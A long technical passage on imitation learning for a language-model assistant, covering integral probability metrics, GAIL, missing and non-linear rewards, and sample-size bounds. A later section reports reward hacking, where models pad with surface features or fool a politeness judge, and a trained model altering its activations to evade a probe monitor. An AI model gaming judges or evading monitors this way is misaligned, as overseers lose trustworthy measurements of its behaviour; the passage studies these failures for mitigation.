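The game works with any class of rewards, and each class defines a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q and a class F, the integral probability metric is

d_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| for any f in F

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists the main examples. The table compares answer lengths using three of them and the distance between means. In the first comparison, the agent writes 20 words half the time and 220 words otherwise, while the assistant always writes 120. In the second, the agent always writes 121 words and the assistant always writes 120.

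| Rewards in the class | Name of the metric | 20 or 220 words vs. 120 | 121 words vs. 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length times a weight between −1 and 1 | Distance between means | 0 | 0.001 |
| Functions that change no faster than length does | Wasserstein distance | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Functions in a kernel ball | Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| All functions between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 2 | 2 |

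The distance between means is zero for the first difference, because both averages are 120 words. It would be zero even if customers liked very short and very long answers but disliked medium ones. Total variation, by contrast, is too sensitive to small differences. One extra word per answer gives the maximum distance of 2, because some reward in the class is 1 for answers of 121 words and −1 for answers of 120. The distance therefore doesn't show whether an imperfect policy is close to matching.

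The kernel ball lies between these extremes. A kernel k is a measure of similarity between two answers, and the table uses a bell curve with a width of 100 words. The ball contains smooth functions built from such similarities, with a limit on their size. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has an exact formula that needs no search for the worst function:

MMD² = average k within the expert's answers + average k within the policy's − 2 × average k between the two

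For the first comparison this is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, and its square root is 0.60. MMD is still a form of feature matching, because it measures the distance between the average values of features that the kernel defines implicitly. Researchers still have to choose the kernel, but they don't have to list the features, so there can be infinitely many.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

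Ho and colleagues had ended by suggesting that a class of rewards large enough to tell any two behaviours apart would allow exact imitation. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, developed such a method, known as GAIL. Their analysis starts from the occupancy measure of a policy:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

A policy's occupancy measure is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. It is a list of feature expectations with one feature for every state–action pair. Any reward is a weighted sum of those features, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward. For a language model that gives a single response, the occupancy measure is the probability of each prompt and response, and matching it means copying the expert's whole distribution.

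Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are negative rewards. They proved that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives the same policy as matching occupancy measures directly. The inverse step uses a regularizer to penalize cost functions, and the choice of regularizer determines how the mismatch is measured. With no penalty, the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With an infinite penalty on every cost function outside Abbeel and Ng's linear class, the result is ordinary feature matching plus an entropy bonus.

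Neither choice suits a large problem with few demonstrations. An exact match to the recorded data would forbid any action that the expert happened not to take in the recordings, and the linear class only works if someone has chosen the right features. Ho and Ermon's own regularizer allows any negative cost. Write the cost as c = log D, where D is between 0 and 1. The penalty is the average of −log D − log(1 − D) over the expert's data. The adversary maximizes the policy's cost minus the expert's cost minus the penalty:

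E_π[log D] − E_E[log D] + E_E[log D + log(1 − D)] = E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)]

The expert's log D terms cancel, leaving the usual training objective of a classifier whose output D is the probability that a state–action pair came from the policy rather than the expert. Searching for a worst-case reward has thus become training a discriminator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), developed earlier to generate images, use the same objective.

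For a given policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). With this D, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures:

D_JS = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), where m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

D_JS is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal. It is an f-divergence but not an integral probability metric, since Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that is both. D_JS does bound total variation, by Pinsker's inequality. If the occupancy measures are scaled to add up to 1, the expected value of any reward between −1 and 1 differs between them by at most 2√D_JS per step. A divergence of 0.01 would therefore guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.2 per step.

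The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample trajectories from the current policy.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at telling them from the expert's.
3. Take a policy step to lower the expected total of log D.

The policy step uses trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The reward is −log D, where D is the discriminator's score. Suppose the assistant apologizes in 30 percent of its answers and asks a clarifying question in 10 percent, while the agent apologizes in 10 percent and asks in 30 percent. If no answer does both and the discriminator uses only these two features, D is 0.75 for an apology and 0.25 for a question. The rewards are 0.29 and 1.39, so the assistant learns to apologize less and ask more. Once its behaviour matches the agent's, D is 0.5 everywhere and all answers get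 the same reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. They trained the experts on each task's true reward, so they could score the imitators, which Abbeel and Ng could not do in their driving experiment. The table gives average rewards for six of the tasks, each with the smallest number of demonstrations tested. Each demonstration had about 50 state–action pairs.

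| Task (demonstrations) | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper (4) | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Walker (4) | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching with a fixed list did as well as the expert on Cartpole and Hopper. On Humanoid, it stayed near half the expert's reward even with 240 demonstrations. On Ant, it did far worse than random actions, which earned −70. More data didn't help on Ant, where it still earned −5,122 with 25 demonstrations. This suggests that the fixed features left out something essential. But Ho and Ermon report only rewards, not how closely the features matched, so poor optimization might also explain the low rewards.

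GAIL did not outperform behavioural cloning on every task. On Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, the expert scored −4.1. With four demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL scored −67.2, or −32.4 with a small entropy bonus. GAIL also needs many interactions with the environment. For HalfCheetah, it learned from four demonstrations containing about 200 state–action pairs in total, but the policy generated 25 million pairs during training. Ho and Ermon say that the experts needed a comparable number to learn from the true reward.

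### The price of a richer class

A larger class protects against more possible true rewards, but its gap is harder to estimate. Estimation fails when the class contains all bounded functions. Two samples of long answers from the same agent would almost never share an answer, so the estimated total variation would be 2 although the true distance is zero. For MMD, Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, whatever the dimension of the data, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. In their bound for the Wasserstein distance, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many. But MMD's guarantee for a given reward is the MMD multiplied by the reward's size in the kernel's norm. That size can be very large for a reward that changes abruptly between similar answers, which makes the guarantee weak.

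*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) studies this tradeoff for neural networks. A discriminator class should be large enough to tell any two distributions apart, yet small enough that a gap measured on samples is close to the real one. Even single-neuron networks of a common type meet the first requirement, because two distributions are identical if none of these networks detects a difference between them. But training never brings the gap to exactly zero, and behaviour can still differ greatly when the gap measured by such a weak class is small. Larger networks detect more differences, but they can also memorize a few hundred demonstrations. A discriminator that has memorized the recorded answers would reward the assistant for repeating them, even if the assistant already behaved exactly like the agent.

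The discriminator can also be hard to optimize. *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2021) proves that learning the Wasserstein discriminator is intractable in general, but practitioners still use it in approximate form. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes InfoGAIL, a variant that replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The original version is also still used, for example as a starting point for imitating several interacting experts in *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026).

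The guarantee for all bounded rewards assumes the best possible discriminator. Ho and Ermon's discriminator was a network with two layers of 100 units, and it took only one gradient step per round. For the linear class and the kernel ball, a formula gives the largest gap on the samples, so a small value means no reward in the class can separate the two samples by much. A trained discriminator, whether a small network or a language model, gives only a lower bound on that gap. If it can't distinguish the policy from the expert, the policy may be a good match, or the discriminator may not have learned to detect the difference.

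## What does the guarantee say when the true reward is not a simple sum of the features?

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the matched features, or close to one. Later theory has relaxed other assumptions but often kept a similar one about the reward. For example, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner can't reproduce, but still assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of rewards the learner guards against. With text, this assumption about the reward can fail in several ways.

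### A missing feature

Suppose customers mainly want correct answers from the support assistant. The real value of an answer is −0.2 × length + 0.2 × politeness + 0.6 × accuracy, where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer still measures only length and politeness. The human agent averages 0.12 on length and 0.70 on politeness and is correct 90 percent of the time, so the agent's answers have an average value of about 0.66. An assistant that matches both averages but is always wrong has an average value of about 0.12.

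Abbeel and Ng's bound covers this case. On a single answer, the part of the reward that the features miss, e, adds at most 2‖e‖∞ to the loss. Adding a constant to the value of every answer doesn't change how the answers compare, so we can count the missing part as +0.3 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one. The bound is then 0.6, which is the entire difference between a correct answer and a wrong one, and the developer already knew before matching anything that the loss from the missing part could not exceed this. If customers cared only about accuracy, e would be the whole reward, and the bound would equal the gap between a perfect assistant and a useless one.

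Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a more precise bound. They scale the true weights w* to length 1 and define the "teaching risk" ρ as the length of the part of w* that falls on features the learner can't see. In the example, the scaled weights are about −0.30, 0.30 and 0.90, so ρ is 0.90. If the learner matches every visible feature exactly, then

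|V(π_E) − V(π)| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(π_E) − μ(π)‖₂

where μ includes the hidden features as well. The loss is small if the reward hardly depends on the hidden features, or if the two policies happen to agree on them. But the developer of the assistant can't calculate either factor without knowing about accuracy. When the hidden difference is unknown, Haug and colleagues replace it with the largest distance between any two policies, which again gives a worst case.

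Their gridworld shows how bad that case can be. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can see only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy walks to the right end and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image walks to the left end and alternates between the first two. Both spend the same amount of time in the middle cell, so the learner can match the expert perfectly and earn exactly the opposite reward. More demonstrations would not help. Haug and colleagues suggest that a teacher who knows about the problem should demonstrate a worse policy that stays near the middle, because its mirror image does less damage. They also suggest giving the learner more features, starting with those that reduce the teaching risk most.

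Nothing in particular pushes an accurate language model toward inaccuracy as it learns to be brief, and a KL penalty limits how far it can drift. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence from the reference model is K, the probability of a correct answer can change by at most √(K/2). Accuracy can therefore fall by at most 10 percentage points when K is 0.02, but when K is 2 the limit is 100 points, which gives no protection. This safeguard also depends on the reference model's accuracy and is unrelated to matching the agent's averages.

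### A non-linear reward

Matching can fail even when the developer measures everything that matters. Let directness, d, run from 0 for an evasive answer to 1 for a blunt one. The agent always answers with d = 0.5, while the assistant is evasive half the time and blunt half the time. Both average 0.5, so the assistant matches the agent. But if customers prefer the middle, so that the value of an answer is −(d − 0.5)², the agent scores 0 on every answer and the assistant scores −0.25.

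Abbeel and Ng's bound is exact in this case. The reward ranges from −0.25 to 0, and the best approximation to it that is linear in d is the constant −0.125, which is off by up to 0.125. The bound is twice this error, 0.25, which equals the actual loss.

The developer can fix the problem by adding d² as a feature. Since −(d − 0.5)² equals −d² + d − 0.25, the reward is a weighted sum of d and d², plus a constant. The average of d² is 0.25 for the agent and 0.5 for the assistant, so their feature averages no longer match. Products of two different features reveal other mismatches. Suppose the company is at fault in 30 percent of complaints, and the agent apologizes in exactly those cases. An assistant that apologizes in a random 30 percent of complaints has the same average for apologies, but the average of apology × fault is 0.30 for the agent and 0.09 for the assistant.

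However, k features have k(k + 1)/2 squares and pairwise products. That is 3 for two features, 2,080 for the 64 features of Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 internal features of LLaMA 7B.

Squares and products may still not be enough. Suppose the agent's directness d is 0.3 in half of its answers and 0.7 in the other half. The assistant's is 0.5 in 84 percent of answers, 0 in 8 percent and 1 in 8 percent. The averages of d, d² and d³ are the same for both. If customers leave whenever an answer is completely evasive or completely blunt, the agent loses nobody and the assistant loses 16 percent of them. Adding d⁴ as a feature would reveal this difference, but other pairs of distributions have the same average d⁴ too. *Feature Selection for Discovering Distributional Treatment Effect Modifiers* (2022) states that the averages of polynomial features, up to any fixed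 degree, do not determine a distribution.

A similar failure occurs in real networks. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds and tried to stop it from relying on the background. One method they tested, LEACE, makes the average activations equal for land and water backgrounds. After applying it at an intermediate layer, they tested whether classifiers could still identify the background from the activations there. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random image with one background above a random image with the other, so 0.5 is chance. A newly fitted linear classifier scored 0.59, but a non-linear one scored above 0.98, because the activations for the two backgrounds still varied in different directions around their shared average. Two layers later, linear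 classifiers could detect the background again, because the network's non-linear steps had turned this difference in variation into a difference in averages.

### Rare disasters

Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so they also assume a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be.

Suppose the developer adds a feature that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the agent never gives a harmful answer. An assistant whose feature averages are within 0.01 of the agent's may still give a harmful answer in one of every hundred cases. This lowers the average reward per answer by 0.01 if the true weight on harm is −1, but by 10 if the weight is −1,000. A loss of 10 is about fifteen times the agent's average reward per answer.

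The developer could divide all the weights by 1,000 to satisfy the assumption, at least approximately. The theorem would then bound the loss at about 0.01. But in these units the agent's average answer is worth less than 0.001, so the bound allows a loss larger than the value of everything else the assistant does. To limit the loss to 0.01 in the original units, the developer would have to match the rate of harmful answers to within one in 100,000. A small tolerance is therefore strict only if the worst event reduces the reward about as much as an ordinary lapse in quality.

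Such uneven weights are not unusual. Neu and Szepesvári tested their methods on a sailing problem with a weight of −100,000 on sailing straight into the wind and weights between −1 and −4 on everything else. A mismatch of 0.01 on the first feature would lower the total reward by 1,000, which is 250 times the magnitude of the largest other weight.

The developer can multiply the harm feature by 1,000 before computing the distance, so that a small difference in harm counts as a large one. But the developer must then know roughly how bad harm is, which feature matching was supposed to make unnecessary. Scaling the feature also requires many more demonstrations, since a few hundred harmless answers can't show that the agent's true rate of harm is below one in 100,000.

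### Features that a model computes

A program can count the words in an answer exactly, but another model usually has to judge politeness, directness or harm. Write the measured feature as the real one plus an error. If the measured averages match exactly, the real averages differ by

(agent's average error) − (assistant's average error)

A judge that rates every answer 0.2 too high does no harm, because the error cancels when the assistant's average is compared with the agent's. The error matters when the judge overrates the assistant's answers more often than the agent's. Suppose the judge gives a politeness of 1 to any answer that contains "thank you" twice and 0 to any other rude answer. An assistant that is always rude but adds the thanks in 70 percent of its answers then averages 0.70, the same as the agent.

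Training tends to find such answers when they are easier to produce than good ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting surface features, such as verbosity and deferential formatting, as the most common form of reward hacking, and explains that these features are easier to produce than better reasoning. It also describes a deeper form, in which a judge checks only the final answer, so a guess with an invented chain of reasoning looks the same as a careful deduction.

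Most of the theory on this subject concerns maximizing a learned score. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, show that a small prediction error on the reference model's answers does not ensure that the optimized policy is good. The exponential weighting in KL-penalized training amplifies errors wherever the learned reward is high. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but correctly gives all other answers 0. The average error is only 0.01. But with β = 1, training multiplies the relative odds of the bad answers by exp(10), or about 22,000, so they make up 96 percent of the output. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that a reward model has to be reliable on whatever answers optimization will reach.

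In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) study a score that is linear in a model's internal features, as many reward models are. In their simplified theory, the true reward is also linear, but the learned weights include a spurious part in directions that have no effect on quality. Let s be the spread of the spurious part's contribution to the score across the model's answers, divided by the spread of the true reward. Picking the best of n answers by the learned score then achieves 1/√(1 + s²) of the true reward that picking by a perfect score would achieve. The loss is 29 percent when the two spreads are equal and 68 percent when the spurious spread is three times as large.

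Matching would be safe in this model because the true reward is a weighted sum of the internal features. A policy with the expert's averages therefore earns the expert's reward, whatever the spurious weights are. The theory also predicts the same percentage loss for every n, so the true reward should keep rising as n grows. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. This suggests that the score's errors get worse on unusual answers, which a fixed set of spurious weights can't reproduce. If the relation between internal features and quality changes in the same way, matching the features' averages is not safe either.

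Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracting a penalty when its predictions were poor. With this penalty and 512 candidates, accuracy on the grade-school problems was 81.1 percent. A developer who matches features could add this prediction error to the features, so that the assistant's answers have to be as typical as the expert's.

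Matching removes one incentive that maximization creates, because the assistant gains nothing by pushing a measured feature beyond the expert's average. But the assistant can still reach that average in whatever way is easiest. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from training that uses measurements of a model's activations as a penalty or reward.

Fel and colleagues trained a model on an arithmetic game in which a forbidden file contained the answer. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, detected attempts to open the file, and a penalty on its score nearly eliminated them. In one version, training could also lower the score by directly changing the activations that the probe read. The original probe's accuracy then fell from 98 percent to 57 percent, close to chance, while in the other versions it stayed between 87 and 90 percent.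 A newly fitted probe regained 97 to 98 percent, so the activations still contained the information in a different form. The behaviour had improved in every version, but in this one the original probe no longer measured it reliably. A developer who used that probe to compute feature averages would no longer know whether they matched.

Response length can also distort a probe's reading. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that probes that averaged over the whole response or used only its last token were very sensitive to length, and that models easily evaded them as responses grew during training.

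If a frozen copy of the model computes the features, training can change them only by changing the text, and the results are much better. Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy of each of two language models to discourage harmful answers, and a separate judge's harmfulness score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the trained models refused 14 to 20 percent of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on a frozen copy to reward a model for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The full system, which also detects doubtful claims and picks the best of 32 corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points of this. It made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become vaguer, and the probes worked equally well on its own activations.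 Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than fooling the probes, but add that more optimization than their 360 training steps could change this. A frozen copy can also still be fooled by text such as the rude answer with two thanks.

### Features rich enough for any reward

For feature matching to guarantee the expert's value under any true reward, a developer would need features so rich that equal feature averages imply equal distributions, because if two distributions differ at all, some reward has a different average under each.

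No manageable list of ordinary features can do this. If a prompt has n possible responses, their probabilities add up to 1, so n − 1 of them are free to vary. Each feature average puts one linear constraint on the probabilities, so with fewer than n − 1 features, some different distributions have the same averages. For text, n − 1 is far more features than anyone could compute.

Kernels define features implicitly, so a developer doesn't have to list them. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) calls a kernel characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average features. The maximum mean discrepancy is then zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel on vectors is characteristic, as are several others that *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists. But most characteristic kernels have infinitely many features, according to *Automated Discovery of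 Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (2024). To use such a kernel on text, a developer first has to turn each prompt and response into a vector. If a correct answer and a wrong one get the same vector, no kernel on the vectors can distinguish them.

Rich features also don't remove the difficulty with approximate matches. Some kernels are universal, meaning that weighted sums of their features can approximate any continuous reward with the missing part e as small as the developer likes. But making e smaller may need larger weights, so a small mismatch can again permit a large loss, as with rare disasters.

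With features this rich, matching the feature expectations exactly means fully imitating the agent, just as it does with Ho and Ermon's occupancy measures. The assistant would have to reproduce the agent's spelling mistakes and favourite phrases as faithfully as the correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning aims at the same distribution without needing any features.

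## How many demonstrations does matching need for text?

The developer has to estimate the averages of a long feature list from recorded answers, and Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the length of the list. When a whole response counts as one action, there is nothing to discount, so γ is 0 and the bound becomes

m ≥ (2k/ε²) · log(2k/δ)

With a tolerance ε of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), matching eight named properties requires about 9,200 demonstrations. Matching all 4,608 activations in three layers of a language model, at 1,536 per layer, requires about 11 million. By this bound, the SFT datasets Lambert describes, which have 10,000 to a million examples, are large enough to match a few properties but not thousands of activations.

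### Where the factor k comes from

The bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be more than necessary, and most of its growth comes from how the proof measures error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimates of all k features are accurate to within τ at once if m is at least log(2k/δ)/(2τ²), which grows only with the logarithm of k. But Abbeel and Ng bound the length of the whole error vector, which is τ√k if each coordinate is off by τ, so they require each coordinate to be accurate to ε/(2√k). Because m is proportional to 1/τ², the √k becomes a factor of k.

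Their own assumptions allow a cheaper route. The absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any one feature:

|w*·(μ̂_E − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖₁ · ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖∞

Here μ̂_E is the average over the demonstrations, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value. It is then enough to estimate every feature to within ε, which takes log(2k/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations, or about 290 for eight features and 610 for 4,608. These figures assume that estimation error can take up the whole tolerance. If the developer reserves half of it for imperfect training, as the 2004 proof does, they rise to about 1,150 and 2,420, which is the original bound divided by k.

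Syed and Schapire proved a guarantee with this logarithmic growth for their algorithm. They split the tolerance more cautiously, so their formula gives about 10,400 demonstrations for eight features and 21,800 for 4,608 features. After corresponding with Abbeel, they believed the same analysis covers the projection version of the 2004 algorithm. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) has the same formula for samples from an expert's long-run distribution of states.

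However, the limit on the sum of the weights is strict for a long list of features. A reward that depends equally on 4,608 activations can give each one a weight of only 1/4,608. If the limit applies to the length of w* instead, each weight can be 1/68. The weights then add up to 68, and the bound on the error is 68 times as large. Reducing the bound to 0.1 again takes 4,608 times as many demonstrations, which eliminates the saving.

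A limit on the length of the feature vectors restores it. If the features of every answer have length at most R and the demonstrations are independent, then

E‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖₂² ≤ R²/m

Independent errors partly cancel in any number of dimensions, so the typical error is at most R/√m, and k doesn't appear in this bound. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) matches activations from three layers of a language model and scales each layer's activations to length 1, so R is √3 before a further rescaling step. With that R, 300 demonstrations are enough for a typical error of 0.1, and about 3,600 are enough for 95 percent confidence that the error is at most 0.1. If all 4,608 activations could range between 0 and 1, R could be as large as 68, and a typical error of 0.1 could require about 460,000 demonstrations.

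For any one true reward, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the number of features. An assistant that matches μ̂_E exactly has expected reward w*·μ̂_E, which is the average true reward of the recorded answers. Nobody can compute this average, but it is still an average of m numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 185 demonstrations bring it within 0.1 of the agent's true average with 95 percent confidence. The larger figures come from requiring a guarantee that holds for every possible reward at once.

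High dimension alone therefore doesn't break the average guarantee, though it can make training harder. If good and bad answers are only 0.05 apart in activation space, w* needs a length of at least 20 for their rewards to differ by 1. Training would then have to match the averages to within 0.005 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The developer also has to estimate the assistant's averages that precisely, which takes prompts and computing time but no additional expert answers.

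### One answer per prompt

These figures are all for averages over prompts. Suppose half of the questions are simple and half are complicated, and the expert writes 100 words for each simple question and 300 for each complicated one. An assistant that does the reverse also averages 200 words. It is off by 200 words on every prompt, but the overall average would not show this, however many demonstrations were collected. If customers prefer brevity on simple questions and detail on complicated ones, with a reward of −1 per thousand words on simple questions and +1 on complicated ones, the expert's average reward is 0.1 and the assistant's is −0.1.

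The developer can detect the swap with features that depend on the question, but distinguishing more kinds of question leaves fewer demonstrations for each kind. If every prompt is treated as its own kind, most datasets have only one answer for each. If the expert would answer a question in 100 words half the time and in 300 words the other half, either answer is 100 words away from the expert's average of 200.

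Single answers still allow some unbiased estimates. Let μ_π(x) and μ_E(x) be the average features of the policy and the expert on prompt x. The squared gap between them, averaged over prompts, is

E‖μ_π(x) − μ_E(x)‖² = E‖μ_π(x)‖² − 2E[μ_π(x)·μ_E(x)] + E‖μ_E(x)‖²

To estimate the first term, the developer samples two answers from the policy for the same prompt and takes the dot product of their features. The second term needs one answer from the policy and one from the expert. Only the last term needs two independent expert answers to the same prompt, and it doesn't depend on the policy, so the developer can drop it without changing the gradient or a comparison between two policies. Jelassi and colleagues rely on this and use four sampled answers and one reference answer per prompt.

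With one recorded answer per question, we can measure the squared distance from μ_π(x) to that answer's features. On average, this loss equals the gap plus the expert's own variance. For the question that the expert answers in 100 or 300 words, an assistant that always writes 200 words has a gap of 0 and a measured loss of 0.01. One that always writes 300 has a gap of 0.01 and a measured loss of 0.02. The difference between the losses equals the difference between the gaps, but a loss of 0.01 alone could also come from an assistant that is 100 words off an expert who never varies. Jelassi and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this variance never shrinks as completions get longer, so the measured loss can rise with length even for a perfect model.

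To find the gap itself, a developer could collect a second expert answer to each prompt in a random sample and use the pairs to estimate the missing term. The square root of the gap limits the shortfall for any reward that is linear in the features, even if the weights change from prompt to prompt, as long as the weight vector's norm never exceeds 1. For the assistant with the reversed lengths, the gap is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, which equals the difference between the expert's 0.1 and the assistant's −0.1.

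Unbiased estimates don't determine how many prompts training needs, because a large model could learn to repeat each recorded answer. That would bring the loss on those prompts to zero, lower than a perfect match would score. The model's behaviour on new prompts would depend on how it generalizes from similar ones, which none of the sample-size formulas above covers. The developer can at least check the loss on held-out prompts.

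### Rare answers

Showing that harm is rare takes many demonstrations, even when there are few features. If all m demonstrations are harmless, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the agent's true rate of harm is below about 3/m. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 harmless demonstrations.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) point out in *Integral Probability Boundaries* that a worst-case gap is also a poor guide to rare events. To adapt one of their numerical examples, suppose answers fall into three types, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent for the agent and 40, 20 and 40 percent for the assistant. Within any given type, the two are equally likely to give a harmful answer. The shares differ by up to 30 percentage points, so if 1 percent of the agent's answers are harmful, the gap alone would allow the assistant a rate of 31 percent. But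 no type is more than four times as common for the assistant as for the agent, so the assistant's rate can be at most 4 percent.

Kulynych and Asoodeh keep this information by calculating the assistant's highest possible rate as a function of the expert's rate, instead of a single gap for all events. They can estimate this curve from samples, even when the functions come from a trained family. But their general error bound multiplies the sampling error on the expert's side by at least the largest ratio between the two distributions. A policy that gives some answers a hundred times as often as the expert would therefore need far more demonstrations than one that stays close to the expert.

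### Discriminators of limited size

With a trained discriminator, the number of parameters, p, plays a role similar to the number of features. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) study the largest gap between generated and real data over all discriminators with p parameters. They prove that a number of samples proportional to p·log(p/ε)/ε², leaving out some other factors, is enough for the largest gap on the samples to be within ε of the largest gap on the full distributions. Intuitively, there are not too many essentially different discriminators of that size, so with enough samples the averages are accurate for all of them at once.

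The same theorem applies to a generator that stores that many real samples and only repeats them at random. No discriminator with p parameters can tell this generator from the real source by more than ε, even though the generator may produce only a tiny fraction of the real source's possible outputs. More real examples don't help, because the discriminator's size is the limit. With a fixed list of k features, even fewer distinct outputs are enough, since k + 1 answers in the right proportions can match the averages exactly. For example, three stock answers can match the support agent's average length and politeness.

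The numbers are less alarming for large discriminators. Leaving out constants and logarithms, p/ε² at ε = 0.1 is 100 million for a discriminator with a million parameters and 100 billion for one with a billion. An assistant with that many different answers would hardly seem repetitive. The theorem also shows only that such a generator exists, not that training would find it. Arora and colleagues show that a single network can be such a generator, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the construction, in which a larger network contains many small generators and uses part of its random input to choose among them.

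Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to look for small supports in practice. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Likewise, if a batch of s generated images probably contains a duplicate, the generator can produce roughly s² different images, or it produces a few of them far too often. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and the researchers checked them by eye for duplicates.

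One standard GAN, trained on more than 200,000 images of faces, produced duplicates in about half of all batches of 400, which suggests it could generate at most about 160,000 different faces. The duplicates did not resemble the nearest training images, so the generator had not simply memorized them. A different design, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million different faces, although its discriminator was about the same size. Another GAN, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, produced duplicates among 50 images of cars or frogs and among 500 images of birds or ships.

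Arora and Zhang also trained GANs with eight sizes of discriminator, the largest about 64 times the smallest. Diversity grew almost in proportion to size before levelling off. This fits the theory, but they call the test crude and say the conclusion needs rechecking. ALI's result also suggests that diversity depends on more than discriminator size.

An assistant can't lose variety in quite the same way, because users keep sending new prompts. But it could give one fixed answer to each prompt where the expert would give many different ones. If each fixed answer is a random draw from the expert's answers and there are enough prompts, the same counting argument applies, and a limited discriminator given one answer at a time can't detect the change. Users who judge each answer separately would be about as satisfied as before, but someone who asks the same question ten times to get ten ideas would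 be less satisfied, because they would get the same answer every time.

For apprenticeship, a small support is therefore a problem only if the true reward depends on something the discriminators can't measure, such as variety. Similarly, Arora and colleagues argue that if the human visual cortex works like a moderately sized network, then a generator's output will look realistic to people if no such network can distinguish it from real images, even if the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

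Larger discriminators would not always solve the problem. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes, as is common in cryptography, that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists. It constructs generators whose output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, although no polynomial-size discriminator whose output changes smoothly enough can tell the two apart. The targets are continuous distributions, not text. If such a network could compute the true reward, that reward would itself serve as a discriminator, so the result matters only for rewards that are harder to compute.

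### A guarantee without a discriminator

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a similar guarantee for language models trained without a discriminator. They consider yes-or-no tests that take as input some text and the h tokens that follow it. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns "yes" for the model's continuation and for the real one, averaged over positions in real documents. Because the input includes the preceding text, a test could detect the assistant that writes long answers to simple questions and short answers to complicated ones.

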